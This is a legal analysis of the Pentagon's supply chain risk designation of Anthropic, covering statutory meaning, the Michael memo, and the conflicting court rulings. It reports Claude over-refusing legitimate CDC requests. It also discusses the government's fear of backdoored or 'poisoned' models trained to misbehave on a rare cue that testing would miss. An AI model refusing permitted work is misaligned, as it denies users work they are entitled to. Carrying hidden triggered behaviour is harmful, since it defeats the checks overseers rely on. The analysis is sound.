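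The Director of National Intelligence published the order on September 15, 2025, though the National Law Review gives the date as September 18. It bars US intelligence agencies from buying or using Acronis products and requires them to remove any they already have. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that the order also applies to contracts involving systems for "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence secrets with extra limits on access. The order has no end date.

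Acronis is Swiss, and Switzerland is not on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, so the act can evidently reach suppliers from friendly countries. The National Law Review observed that the order gives no reason for the exclusion, so it is impossible to tell how much Acronis's nationality mattered. Officials may have known of some link to a hostile state, or may have been worried about the software itself. Either way, because Acronis is a foreign company, its case is not a precedent for excluding an American one.

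### Who counts as an "adversary"

Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but the Pentagon proposed the word, and its dictionary of military terms at the time described an adversary as a party that is potentially hostile and against which the use of force may be envisaged. This is one reason to read the word as meaning a foreign power or someone working for one. The definition fits foreign armies and terrorist groups, but it would be strange to apply it to a software vendor in a contract dispute.

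The Pentagon's 2012 instruction, which refers to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", gives this reading some support. The department wrote it less than two years after obtaining the power it had asked for, so it is decent evidence of how officials understood the law before any dispute with Anthropic. But "foreign" in that phrase describes only the intelligence services, and terrorists can be American. The listed groups have in common that they would deliberately do the military serious harm.

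Congress has also used the phrase "foreign adversary" in other technology laws. The best known is the 2024 act that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned. That act applies to apps controlled by a foreign adversary, and it lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries. Anthropic's supporters can argue from such laws that when Congress refers to adversaries in technology law, it means hostile states and the companies that answer to them.

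The same laws help the government at least as much, because they show that Congress wrote in a foreign link when it wanted one, and it wrote none into section 3252. Later statutes are only weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2011, since different lawmakers wrote them. But there are older examples, such as the 1996 law under which the State Department designates terrorist groups, which requires a "foreign organization".

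The fiscal 2019 defense act is even stronger evidence that "adversary" does not mean only a foreign adversary. In section 889, Congress allowed suppliers to be added only if they were connected to "a covered foreign country", which it defined as China. In section 881, it reenacted the older power using the word "adversary" without "foreign". Anthropic's supporters might answer that Congress just copied the older text without reconsidering the word, which is quite possible. Even so, a court would normally hesitate to insert "foreign" into one section of an act that uses the word a few pages later.

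Usage in computer security also favors a broader meaning. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes security standards for federal agencies, defined an adversary in a 2012 guide as an individual, group, organization or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. An adversary under that definition doesn't have to be foreign, but the definition does require harmful conduct or intent, as the military definition does.

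These sources suggest that "adversary" describes hostility toward the United States or its military, wherever the hostile party comes from. An American company could meet that description, but the standard would be high. A company that wants to sell the Pentagon a product on terms the Pentagon dislikes is not obviously hostile in this sense.

The adversary and the supplier do not have to be the same, a point that much of the argument over nationality overlooks. Section 3252 defines supply chain risk by what an adversary might do to a system, while the covered procurement actions exclude a "source", meaning a supplier. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had planted malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, which then sent the updates to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. SolarWinds was a victim, but its software carried the risk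 that section 3252 describes, even if only a foreign power can be an adversary.

The covered procurement actions fit this reading, because one ground for exclusion is failing a qualification standard, which an honest American company with poor security could easily do. So the Pentagon can use section 3252 to exclude a US company without calling the company an adversary, provided it identifies an adversary who might work through the company.

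The Pentagon did not rely on that theory against Anthropic. The risk assessment by Under Secretary Emil Michael (the Michael memo) called the company itself "a hostile party". It attributed the growing risk to Anthropic's terms of service, its alleged demand for an approval role in operations, its dealings with the press, and an executive's question about one military operation. Because these were all things that Anthropic or its leaders had supposedly done, the government had to show that the company could itself be the adversary to succeed under section 3252.

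### "Any person" in section 4713

The government did not have this problem under section 4713, because a company normally counts as a "person" and "any" usually broadens a term. The Supreme Court has sometimes read "any" more narrowly. In the most relevant case, from 2005, it held that a gun law about people convicted "in any court" covered only American courts. But it did so because Congress usually legislates with domestic matters in mind, which would be a weak reason to exclude American companies from "any person".

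The procedure in section 4713 fits a law that covers domestic suppliers. It gives a supplier 30 days to reply and lets it petition the D.C. Circuit. Foreign companies can use both, but Congress plainly expected suppliers with lawyers and business in the United States.

The section also bans exclusions based solely on foreign ownership. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, an outside party's brief supporting the company's request to suspend the determination, cites that ban as a rejection of "proxy reasoning". The foundation uses the ban, along with what it describes as the statute's technical and operational definition of risk, to argue that Congress wanted exclusions to follow concrete standards. But the ban weakens Anthropic's position on the question of nationality. If foreign ownership alone is not enough to exclude a supplier,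 because what matters is the actual risk, it is hard to see why American ownership alone should protect one.

Anthropic bases its case for a narrower reading on the act's purpose. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes section 4713 as a rarely used law meant to stop "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors", and objects to its use against an American technology company. The March motion described a law against hostile nation states "and other bad actors". CCIA similarly says the act protects against "malicious foreign cyber espionage".

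This is largely right about what worried Congress. But lawmakers often respond to one danger with a law that also covers similar dangers from other sources, and courts generally apply the words they chose. Anthropic's own phrases can also include Americans. An "anti-American actor" can be a US citizen, and "other bad actors" must mean someone besides hostile states. These descriptions all involve malice, and the company mentions its nationality chiefly as a reason to doubt that it bears any toward the Pentagon.

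No agency is known to have used these laws against a US company before. That is some evidence of how officials had understood them, and it may lead a judge to examine the Pentagon's reasons more closely. The evidence is weak, though, because agencies have rarely used either power in public.

### Two test cases

The table shows whether several hypothetical situations would fall within the definition of a supply chain risk under different readings of the two laws. In one, a foreign intelligence service secretly controls an American software company through a chain of investors. In another, an engineer at an ordinary American company hides a destructive function in code meant for a weapons system, either for a foreign service or because of a grudge. In a third, the owners of an American company want to cripple the military for reasons of their own.

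| | No US company is ever covered | "Adversary" means a foreign power or its agents | "Adversary" means anyone hostile | "Any person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm secretly run by a foreign service | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US firm with an engineer working for a foreign service | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US firm with an engineer acting on a grudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US firm whose owners plan sabotage, with no foreign tie | No | No | Yes | Yes |

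Congress is very unlikely to have meant a law against infiltrated suppliers to exempt all US companies. Forming an American company is cheap, and a competent foreign intelligence service that wanted to get into Pentagon systems would form one to avoid the law.

Limiting "adversary" to foreign powers and their agents avoids that result and fits what Congress was worried about in 2010. The case of the engineer shows the weakness of this limit. Malicious code does the same harm to a weapons system whoever is behind it, and finding out who that is can take months. If the Pentagon could use section 3252 only after tracing the code to a foreign state, it might have to leave the supplier in place during the most dangerous period or assume a foreign connection it could not prove.

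Under the foreign-only reading, the Pentagon could still respond to domestic sabotage by canceling the contract, barring the company from government work through the ordinary debarment process, or referring the engineer for prosecution. That reading is therefore not absurd. But the statutes describe who must be behind the sabotage only as "an adversary" in one and "any person" in the other.

A "yes" in the table means only that the definition could be met. The Secretary would still have to make the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. That could be difficult if the threat is one disloyal engineer at an otherwise sound company, because the company could dismiss the engineer, and the Pentagon could inspect the code and demand a clean version. If a foreign intelligence service controls the company, there may be no less intrusive measure worth trying, because the people who pose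 the threat would have to carry it out.

All of these examples involve someone who secretly means to do harm, so they would fall under section 4713 even if, as Anthropic contends, its definition covers only malicious or deceptive acts. But Anthropic told the Pentagon what its restrictions were. The two courts disagreed on whether a supplier's open conduct can satisfy either definition, which is a separate question from where the supplier is based.

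### What the courts held about US companies

Neither court held that US companies are exempt. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California came closest, in remarks about whom Congress had in mind. She wrote that section 3252 lacks the usual protections for contractors "presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors" without due process rights. She also described Congress's focus as sabotage by foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors.

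The word "most" allows for exceptions, and other passages assume that some adversaries could be domestic. In discussing due process, Judge Lin described a foreign actor without constitutional rights and "a hostile party that does not significantly rely on federal contracting" as targets that might have no claim to advance notice. The second category would be unnecessary if every adversary were foreign.

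The judge decided whether Anthropic met the definition by looking at its conduct. She wrote that a technology vendor does not become "a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on contract terms, and she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would covertly commit sabotage. On that reasoning, section 3252 would not cover a French or Canadian company that had behaved the same way, but it could cover an American company that the Pentagon had good grounds to suspect of planning sabotage.

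Nationality did affect her ruling on due process. Because Anthropic is a domestic company with substantial federal business, it could invoke the Fifth Amendment's guarantee, which many foreign suppliers could not. That guarantee governs how the government must treat a company before excluding it, but not which companies the statute covers.

The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the section 4713 determination against an American company, which it could not have done if "any person" excluded American companies. According to CCIA, the majority also rejected any requirement of bad motive and held that the classification could depend on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic called itself American to show its loyalty to the United States, but that loyalty is irrelevant if motive is irrelevant.

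Judge Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that she thought the statute did not authorize the Pentagon's action. At the May argument, she said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, as CCIA quotes it, she wrote that the act is aimed at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". An American can commit such acts as easily as a foreigner. If the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and adopts her reading, Anthropic would win because it was open about its restrictions, but an American company that hid a destructive function in its software could still be excluded.

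## Whether refusing contract terms creates a risk of sabotage under section 3252

The government has pointed to no occasion on which Anthropic tried to interfere with a Pentagon system. Its case under section 3252 is a prediction that the company might do so in future, and it bases that prediction largely on the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The argument has four steps:

1. By insisting on restrictions tighter than the law, Anthropic was seeking a veto over military operations.
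2. The Pentagon cannot trust a supplier that insists on such a veto and criticizes it in public.
3. A supplier that the Pentagon cannot trust might secretly change how its AI model behaves, and nobody can see inside a model well enough to rule that out.
4. The chance of such a change is a risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a national security system.

### The Michael memo

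Under Secretary Michael set out most of this reasoning in his four-page memo of March 2. The memo is the only analysis behind the designation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's file also held a vendor's due diligence report from February 26, but the court found no evidence of the alleged risks in it.

Michael wrote in the memo that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contracts, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk" in section 3252. If that were right, the Pentagon would not need to predict any tampering, because the contract terms themselves would be the risk.

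Michael also warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology", or change Claude's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. He described a risk of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the box might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". (A backdoor is a concealed way into a system or, in an AI model, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.) Because AI models are opaque, an unapproved change by the supplier could introduce weaknesses that are hard to detect.

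Michael wrote that the dispute started as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and became "an unacceptable national security threat" over months of talks. His reasons for the change all concern what Anthropic said and asked for during that time, not its software.

### The alleged veto

The restrictions do not let Anthropic stop an operation, although the word "veto" suggests that they do, because Anthropic can enforce them only through the contract. If the military ignored them, Anthropic could at most complain, go to court or decline to supply the next model.

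Michael's evidence for something stronger was a meeting on December 4, 2025. In the memo, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a March 24 court declaration, he explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The Pentagon would have to call only for a use that the contract otherwise prohibited, so the offer loosened the restriction, though a commander could reasonably dislike phoning a software company during a crisis. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to limit operational decisions except through its usage policies. In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role and said it had proposed contract language disavowing an operational veto.

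A restriction can cause problems even when nobody can enforce it by technical means. A contractor that supplies Claude to the military might hesitate to allow a use that could put it in breach, and lawyers might delay an operation while they disagree about what "mass surveillance" covers. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's limits created this kind of operational uncertainty for the military, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Such uncertainty is a good reason to want different terms or a different supplier, but it does not show that the supplier might commit sabotage.

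### Reasons for distrusting Anthropic

By the summer the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so it needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. At a hearing on July 30, Judge Lin asked what specific facts lay behind the distrust. According to Parloff's (2026) live account of the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, agreed that there had to be some. He listed several and argued that together they amounted to more than any one did alone.

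In one incident, an Anthropic executive put a question about a military operation to a contractor that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Harlow said that the question had alarmed the contractor and reflected a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a later model. He would not describe the question further in public because it concerned active operations. Judge Lin observed in her ruling that the file did not show whether the executive was worried about the morality of the operation or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

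Harlow also cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some legitimate prompts. He presented it as a preview of what a guardrail could do in combat, when lives might depend on the answer. But the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it heard. The incident shows that built-in limits can obstruct legitimate work. Nothing in the file suggests that Anthropic hid the limits or meant them to do harm.

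A third item was a memo Amodei sent to his staff on February 27, attacking the Pentagon's public statements and dismissing the safeguards in its deal with OpenAI, a rival AI company, as "safety theater". The news site The Information published the memo on March 4. Hegseth had signed the designation on March 3, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the Pentagon knew of the memo then. Semafor reported that the leak spurred officials to follow through on their threat, which is hard to reconcile with the designation's date.

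The rest of the case for distrust was mainly Anthropic's refusal of the terms and its public criticism. Harlow argued that a court may treat speech as evidence of intent. Anthropic had said that dropping the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values", and there is a serious argument that a company with such strong convictions might be tempted to build the restrictions quietly into the model after failing to get them into the contract.

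Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage in secret. Taking a public stand only makes the customer suspicious. This reply does not fully answer the government's argument that a company might turn to sabotage after open persuasion had failed. But Anthropic could keep to its values more easily by giving up the business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Since Anthropic was willing to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million, it had little reason to keep the agreement and sabotage the Pentagon.

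### What Anthropic can do to a model in use

Anthropic answered the memo's technical claims with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. In the California case, the government did not dispute their account of the technology.

Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. Once the model is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's D.C. Circuit filing, reported that Anthropic has no "kill switch". Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The feature cannot intervene during a conversation, while the commercial version's safeguards sometimes can.

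A deployed model also does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch Claude overnight, as a software company can patch an ordinary program. It has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one completely. Because Anthropic cannot feed new data into a model after delivery, "drift" as Michael described it cannot occur. A fixed model may become less useful as the world changes, but that is true of every supplier's models.

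Before a new model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own security tests and evaluations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

These facts rule out the memo's main scenario, in which Anthropic disables Claude during an operation. The government offered no evidence that the company could do this, and Judge Lin took that as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". In the D.C. Circuit, however, Michael filed a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery as well as before. One apparently involved Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access,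 and that they would work under the Pentagon's oversight.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can influence a model until the Pentagon deploys it, as any company that trains a model can. Testing reduces the risk of tampering before delivery but does not eliminate it, because testers can try only so many prompts, and a model trained to misbehave on one rare cue could pass every test that leaves out the cue. Judge Lin noted that the government gave no evidence that its tests would miss a weakness Anthropic had planted. The government also did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic software already in use had found anything wrong. Its concern about hidden behavior is reasonable for AI in general, but it did not connect that concern to anything Anthropic had done to a model.

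### From interference during operations to "model poisoning"

As the case went on, the government relied more and more on the possibility that Anthropic would tamper with Claude before delivering it. On March 17 its lawyers told the court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", in a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Michael declared the same day that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By summary judgment the government was calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version trained to behave harmfully. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access to deployed models "is not DoW's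 true concern".

The poisoning theory was not a new invention. Michael had written in the memo that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" the model in advance, though Judge Lin considered this a secondary concern there. (She also treated the change of emphasis as evidence of pretext, a separate ground for her ruling.)

Harlow made the fullest case for the theory at the July hearing. He said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart and check it against the specifications, but AI models are enormous and opaque. He added that the Pentagon needs the latest models, and each new version gives Anthropic another chance to slip in a guardrail that reflects a new company policy. Judge Lin asked how this differed from buying drones, since any shipment might contain a component that makes the aircraft destroy itself. Harlow answered that the Pentagon cannot inspect an AI model the way it can inspect hardware,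 or even traditional software.

Mongan pointed out that all leading AI companies make opaque models and have privileged access to them. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief makes the same argument about the concern over its foreign employees, since many of its competitors also employ foreign nationals. The opacity of AI models explains why the Pentagon has to trust its suppliers, but does not show that Anthropic deserves less trust than the others.

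The poisoning theory also weakened the link between sabotage and the contract dispute. According to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief, the government told the California court in March that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the government's contract term. That is an odd position for a customer that fears sabotage, because a dishonest supplier could sign the contract and tamper with the model anyway. By the summer the government was arguing that it worried about secret changes regardless of its contractual rights. That position is more logical, but it makes the refusal to sign much less important as evidence.

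The Pentagon also controls when it installs a new model. If it distrusts the next version of Claude, it can buy from a competitor or keep the version it has already tested, though keeping the old version would mean falling behind.

### Judge Lin's reading of "sabotage" and "subvert"

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first considered Michael's claim that restrictive terms meet the definition by themselves. She held that the text of section 3252 "is directed at covert acts or hacks", not at "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She cited the 2010 Senate committee report's concern with malicious code in support.

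The word "covert" does not appear in the statute, and this is the part of her reasoning most open to attack on appeal. People can commit sabotage openly, as when strikers wreck machinery in front of their managers. Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief quotes a dictionary that defines sabotage as ruining or disabling something "deliberately and maliciously (frequently by indirect means)". Under that definition, sabotage is often concealed but does not have to be.

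Even if secrecy isn't required, Michael's claim has a problem because the definition describes harm that someone does to a system. A supplier that refuses to sign a contract does nothing to the system, and if it signs with restrictions, the Pentagon gets what it agreed to buy. Limits trained into the model itself are a harder case. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, a month after Judge Lin's decision, but it was applying the broader wording of section 4713.

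The poisoning theory, by contrast, does describe a covert act. If Anthropic promised the Pentagon an unrestricted model and secretly trained it to refuse certain lawful orders, "otherwise subvert" would fit fairly well. Judge Lin objected to the evidence for this theory. She wrote that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from Anthropic's open insistence on the restrictions, together with one executive's question, to the fear that Anthropic would become a saboteur. She added that sabotage would ordinarily be a surprising end to months of "cordial" negotiations.

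Many companies that supply defense software could hide an unwanted function in an update. Judge Lin was also concerned that the government's reading would let the Secretary exclude almost any of them he distrusted after a difficult negotiation. Congress allowed an exclusion only when it is "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk". Judge Lin reasoned that this condition would mean little if the Secretary could meet it by deciding that a supplier was too arrogant to trust. Under the government's reading, he could also avoid the ordinary debarment rules, which protect contractors against exclusion without a fair process.

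Harlow had tried to limit the power by accepting that distrust must rest on specific facts. But hard bargaining, awkward questions and complaints to the press are common in commercial disputes, so requiring facts of this kind would not narrow the power much. A stricter test might require signs of deceit, such as an undisclosed change to a model or a false answer during testing. The government did not claim to have found either.

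### Deference and operational uncertainty

The government's main legal reply was that predicting supply chain risk is within the Pentagon's special expertise, so the court's review should be at its "most deferential". The statute gives this argument some support. It refers to what an adversary "may" do and sets no minimum probability, and in 2024 Congress dropped the step that required officials to find a "significant" risk. Officials who wait for proof of sabotage may also get it too late to prevent harm. Soldiers could die if sabotaged software fails in combat, which is worse than the loss of business and reputation a company suffers if it is wrongly excluded.

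This deference does not cover the meaning of "sabotage", because courts now decide for themselves what a statute means. Judge Lin wrote that even with "maximum deference" to the government's prediction, she saw no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would covertly commit sabotage. The memo's errors weaken the government's case for deference, because judges defer to an agency when they expect it to know its subject better than they do, and Michael had misunderstood how much control Anthropic had over software running on the Pentagon's own systems.

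The government may have a better chance of challenging how Judge Lin learned this. Courts normally consider only the agency's own file, and Ramasamy's declaration was not in it. Judge Lin admitted the declaration as technical background, noting that the file did not cover the subject and that the government had also relied on the declaration. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent it to the Pentagon, but the company did not know the basis for the designation until after it sued. Judge Lin added that her conclusion did not depend on the declaration, which would limit the damage to her ruling if an appeals court excluded it.

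The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The day after Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) agreed with her in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he objected that she had discounted the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The institute argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on its technology can be a risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

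Senior officials have made similar points. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, Fox News reported. In a March podcast quoted by Semafor, Michael worried that Claude might have a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture and its constitution, the document describing the values the company trains Claude to have. He did not want Lockheed Martin to use such a model to design weapons, but he did not object to Boeing using it for commercial jets.

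These objections matter to a military customer, because officers who build a plan around Claude need to know that it will perform as expected. But the objections describe an unsuitable supplier, and section 3252 is about adversaries. A court could extend the section to risks without hostile intent only by reading "otherwise subvert" much more loosely than the words before it in the definition. The Pentagon can also decline to buy from an unsuitable supplier, which Anthropic accepts.

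Not buying is a weaker solution when Anthropic is a subcontractor. A weapons maker could use Claude without any contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not adequately address this. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in the memo. She also cited a rule that generally stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies that the government has debarred, suspended or proposed to debar. That rule might not help, because the government would first have to start such a process, and the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. A more practical option, which Anthropic suggests in its D.C. Circuit brief, is for the Pentagon to restrict subcontractors' use of Claude through clauses in its contracts.

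Congress may settle the question for future disputes. An eyewitness account of the July hearing, *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), mentions a pending defense bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would be weak evidence that current law allows these designations, because legislators also write amendments to confirm what they believe a law already means. The government could still argue that nobody would propose the ban otherwise.

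## Whether limits built into Claude count as manipulation under section 4713

Under section 4713 the government could avoid the hardest parts of its California case. It did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary, and the list of conduct in the definition ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". In its September 25 decision, published as 192 F.4th 537, the D.C. Circuit majority held that a company can meet this definition by building limits into its product that stop a customer from using it as the customer wishes, even if the company acts openly and with good motives. Judge Henderson thought Congress had meant something much narrower. The disagreement was mainly about the word "manipulate", but it matters beyond Anthropic because many software companies build similar limits into their products.

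### How the majority read the definition

The relevant part of section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function or use. Anthropic argued that the definition as a whole describes hostile acts, so a company acting in good faith could not meet it.

Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, relied on dictionary definitions. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition includes a motive, so a librarian who declines to lend a rare book denies it to the reader even if the librarian wishes the reader no harm.

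The first two items listed before "manipulate", sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, are plainly hostile, but the majority concluded that the list requires neither a bad motive nor concealment. The third item, "extract data", gives that conclusion some support, because backup tools and search engines routinely extract data with their owners' approval. Anthropic's side can answer that Congress listed data extraction because thieves do it, and that nobody would call a nightly backup a supply chain risk.

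The majority's definition of manipulation requires no bad motive, but an ordinary defect probably still falls outside it because it is unintended. An engineer whose bug crashes a radar, for example, has not skillfully arranged anything. Anthropic, by contrast, does intend Claude to refuse certain requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic does so with "noble intentions" but held that this made no difference.

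The judges interpreted the statute themselves. CCIA notes that they gave the Pentagon "more deference" on whether the risk existed, because that question involves "assessments of national security". The combination greatly helps the government. If a supplier meets the definition by restricting its product for any reason, an official has to predict very little, and a court that defers to the prediction will rarely overturn it.

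### What Anthropic trains into Claude

The D.C. Circuit majority treated it as undisputed that Anthropic encodes restrictions that stop Claude from doing what Anthropic does not want it to do. In describing Claude's training, the majority noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing particular tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, described the constitution as a set of principles such as "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

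The two usage restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed exist only in the contract, and a contract term that does not affect the software does not obviously "manipulate" its design. The majority's reasoning therefore requires a connection between the limits Anthropic trains into Claude and the limits it writes into contracts.

Under Claude's constitution, it is fairly predictable that Claude will refuse to help with nerve gas, but harder to predict how a general disposition to respect privacy will affect what it does. That disposition might lead Claude to refuse a lawful intelligence task that nobody at Anthropic had considered, and an officer planning an operation could not foresee that refusal from the contract.

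Anthropic, however, gave the government a model that it had trained to refuse less. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* quotes the company's complaint, which describes the government's Claude as "less prone to refuse requests" that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians. Claude's usual limits on attacking critical infrastructure and working on weapons delivery do not apply when it serves the military. A company that planned to obstruct the Pentagon seems unlikely to have loosened these limits. But the same evidence confirms that Anthropic decides how much each version of Claude will refuse, and the majority cared about that control.

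Anthropic argued that it has no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Lin had noted that the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness. On the majority's reading, the government doesn't need such evidence, because a limit that Anthropic announces in advance is as much a manipulation as a hidden one, and a test can reveal a limit without removing it.

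### The refusals and the overseas operation

The majority relied on Claude's refusals to government users, including the 2025 incident at the CDC. Judge Lin had discounted that incident partly because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude. That reason is weaker under section 4713, because the Pentagon's determination covers all of Anthropic's products, including commercial ones that a military contractor might use.

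The incident still fits the definition less well than it first appears. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse the CDC's legitimate requests. It seems to have built a safeguard that was too broad, which is closer to a defect than to a skillful arrangement. The refusals would count only if "so as to deny" means "with the result of denying", and on that reading any safety feature that mistakenly blocks legitimate requests would be a manipulation.

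Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the overseas operation "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic itself put press reports in the record that said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a data analysis software company, about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

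The majority treated this episode as a dispute over what the contract allowed. Judge Lin described it as a question of unclear motive, and noted that Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object. The accounts differ partly because Judge Lin asked whether the episode gave grounds to suspect covert sabotage, while the majority needed only a reasonable doubt about how Anthropic would restrict Claude. Amodei's assurance also bears on that doubt, and it weakens the majority's account more than the details of the CDC incident do. A customer may have reasons to discount a supplier's assurance, but it is at least direct evidence of the supplier's intent.

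### Two ways to state the holding

In its sentence about "noble intentions", the majority treats Anthropic as already manipulating Claude through the way it trains the model. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes another sentence, in which the majority places the danger in the future, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary".

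That second sentence supports a narrower rule, as it describes a supplier that builds in a limit contrary to what the Pentagon believes it has bought. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, had described much the same fear at a hearing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes him as worrying that Anthropic, "instead of merely raising concerns", would alter the software so it did not work as the Pentagon expected.

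Under the broader sentence, a vendor can be a supply chain risk because of a limit that both sides know about and have agreed to. The narrower sentence applies only if the vendor is likely to override an agreed use. Even then, the word "deems" lets the Pentagon decide what the contract allows, which is an awkward standard when the parties disagree about that in good faith.

In rejecting Anthropic's First Amendment claim, however, the majority wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted by Reason. It therefore attributed the exclusion to a term that Anthropic would not sign, whereas the statutory part of the opinion located the danger in how Anthropic designs Claude. The two accounts are compatible if the refusal to sign indicates how the company will train its next model. But the contract dispute then becomes a large part of the evidence of manipulation, which is what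 Judge Henderson objected to.

### The May argument and Judge Henderson's dissent

The panel was already visibly divided when it heard the case on May 19. According to Bloomberg Government, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all. Katsas raised the technology's unpredictability, and Rao raised the "black box" problem. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude.

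*US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer as well as Anthropic's, and that Judge Henderson described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach." Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Pentagon had invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

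Judge Henderson's dissent applied the same rules of construction as the majority, along with legislative history, and reached the opposite result. She reasoned that "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" show that Congress meant manipulation to cover intentional, deceptive acts of subversion. She wrote that the majority had adopted the Secretary's "sterilized definition" of manipulation. She concluded that the Act does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

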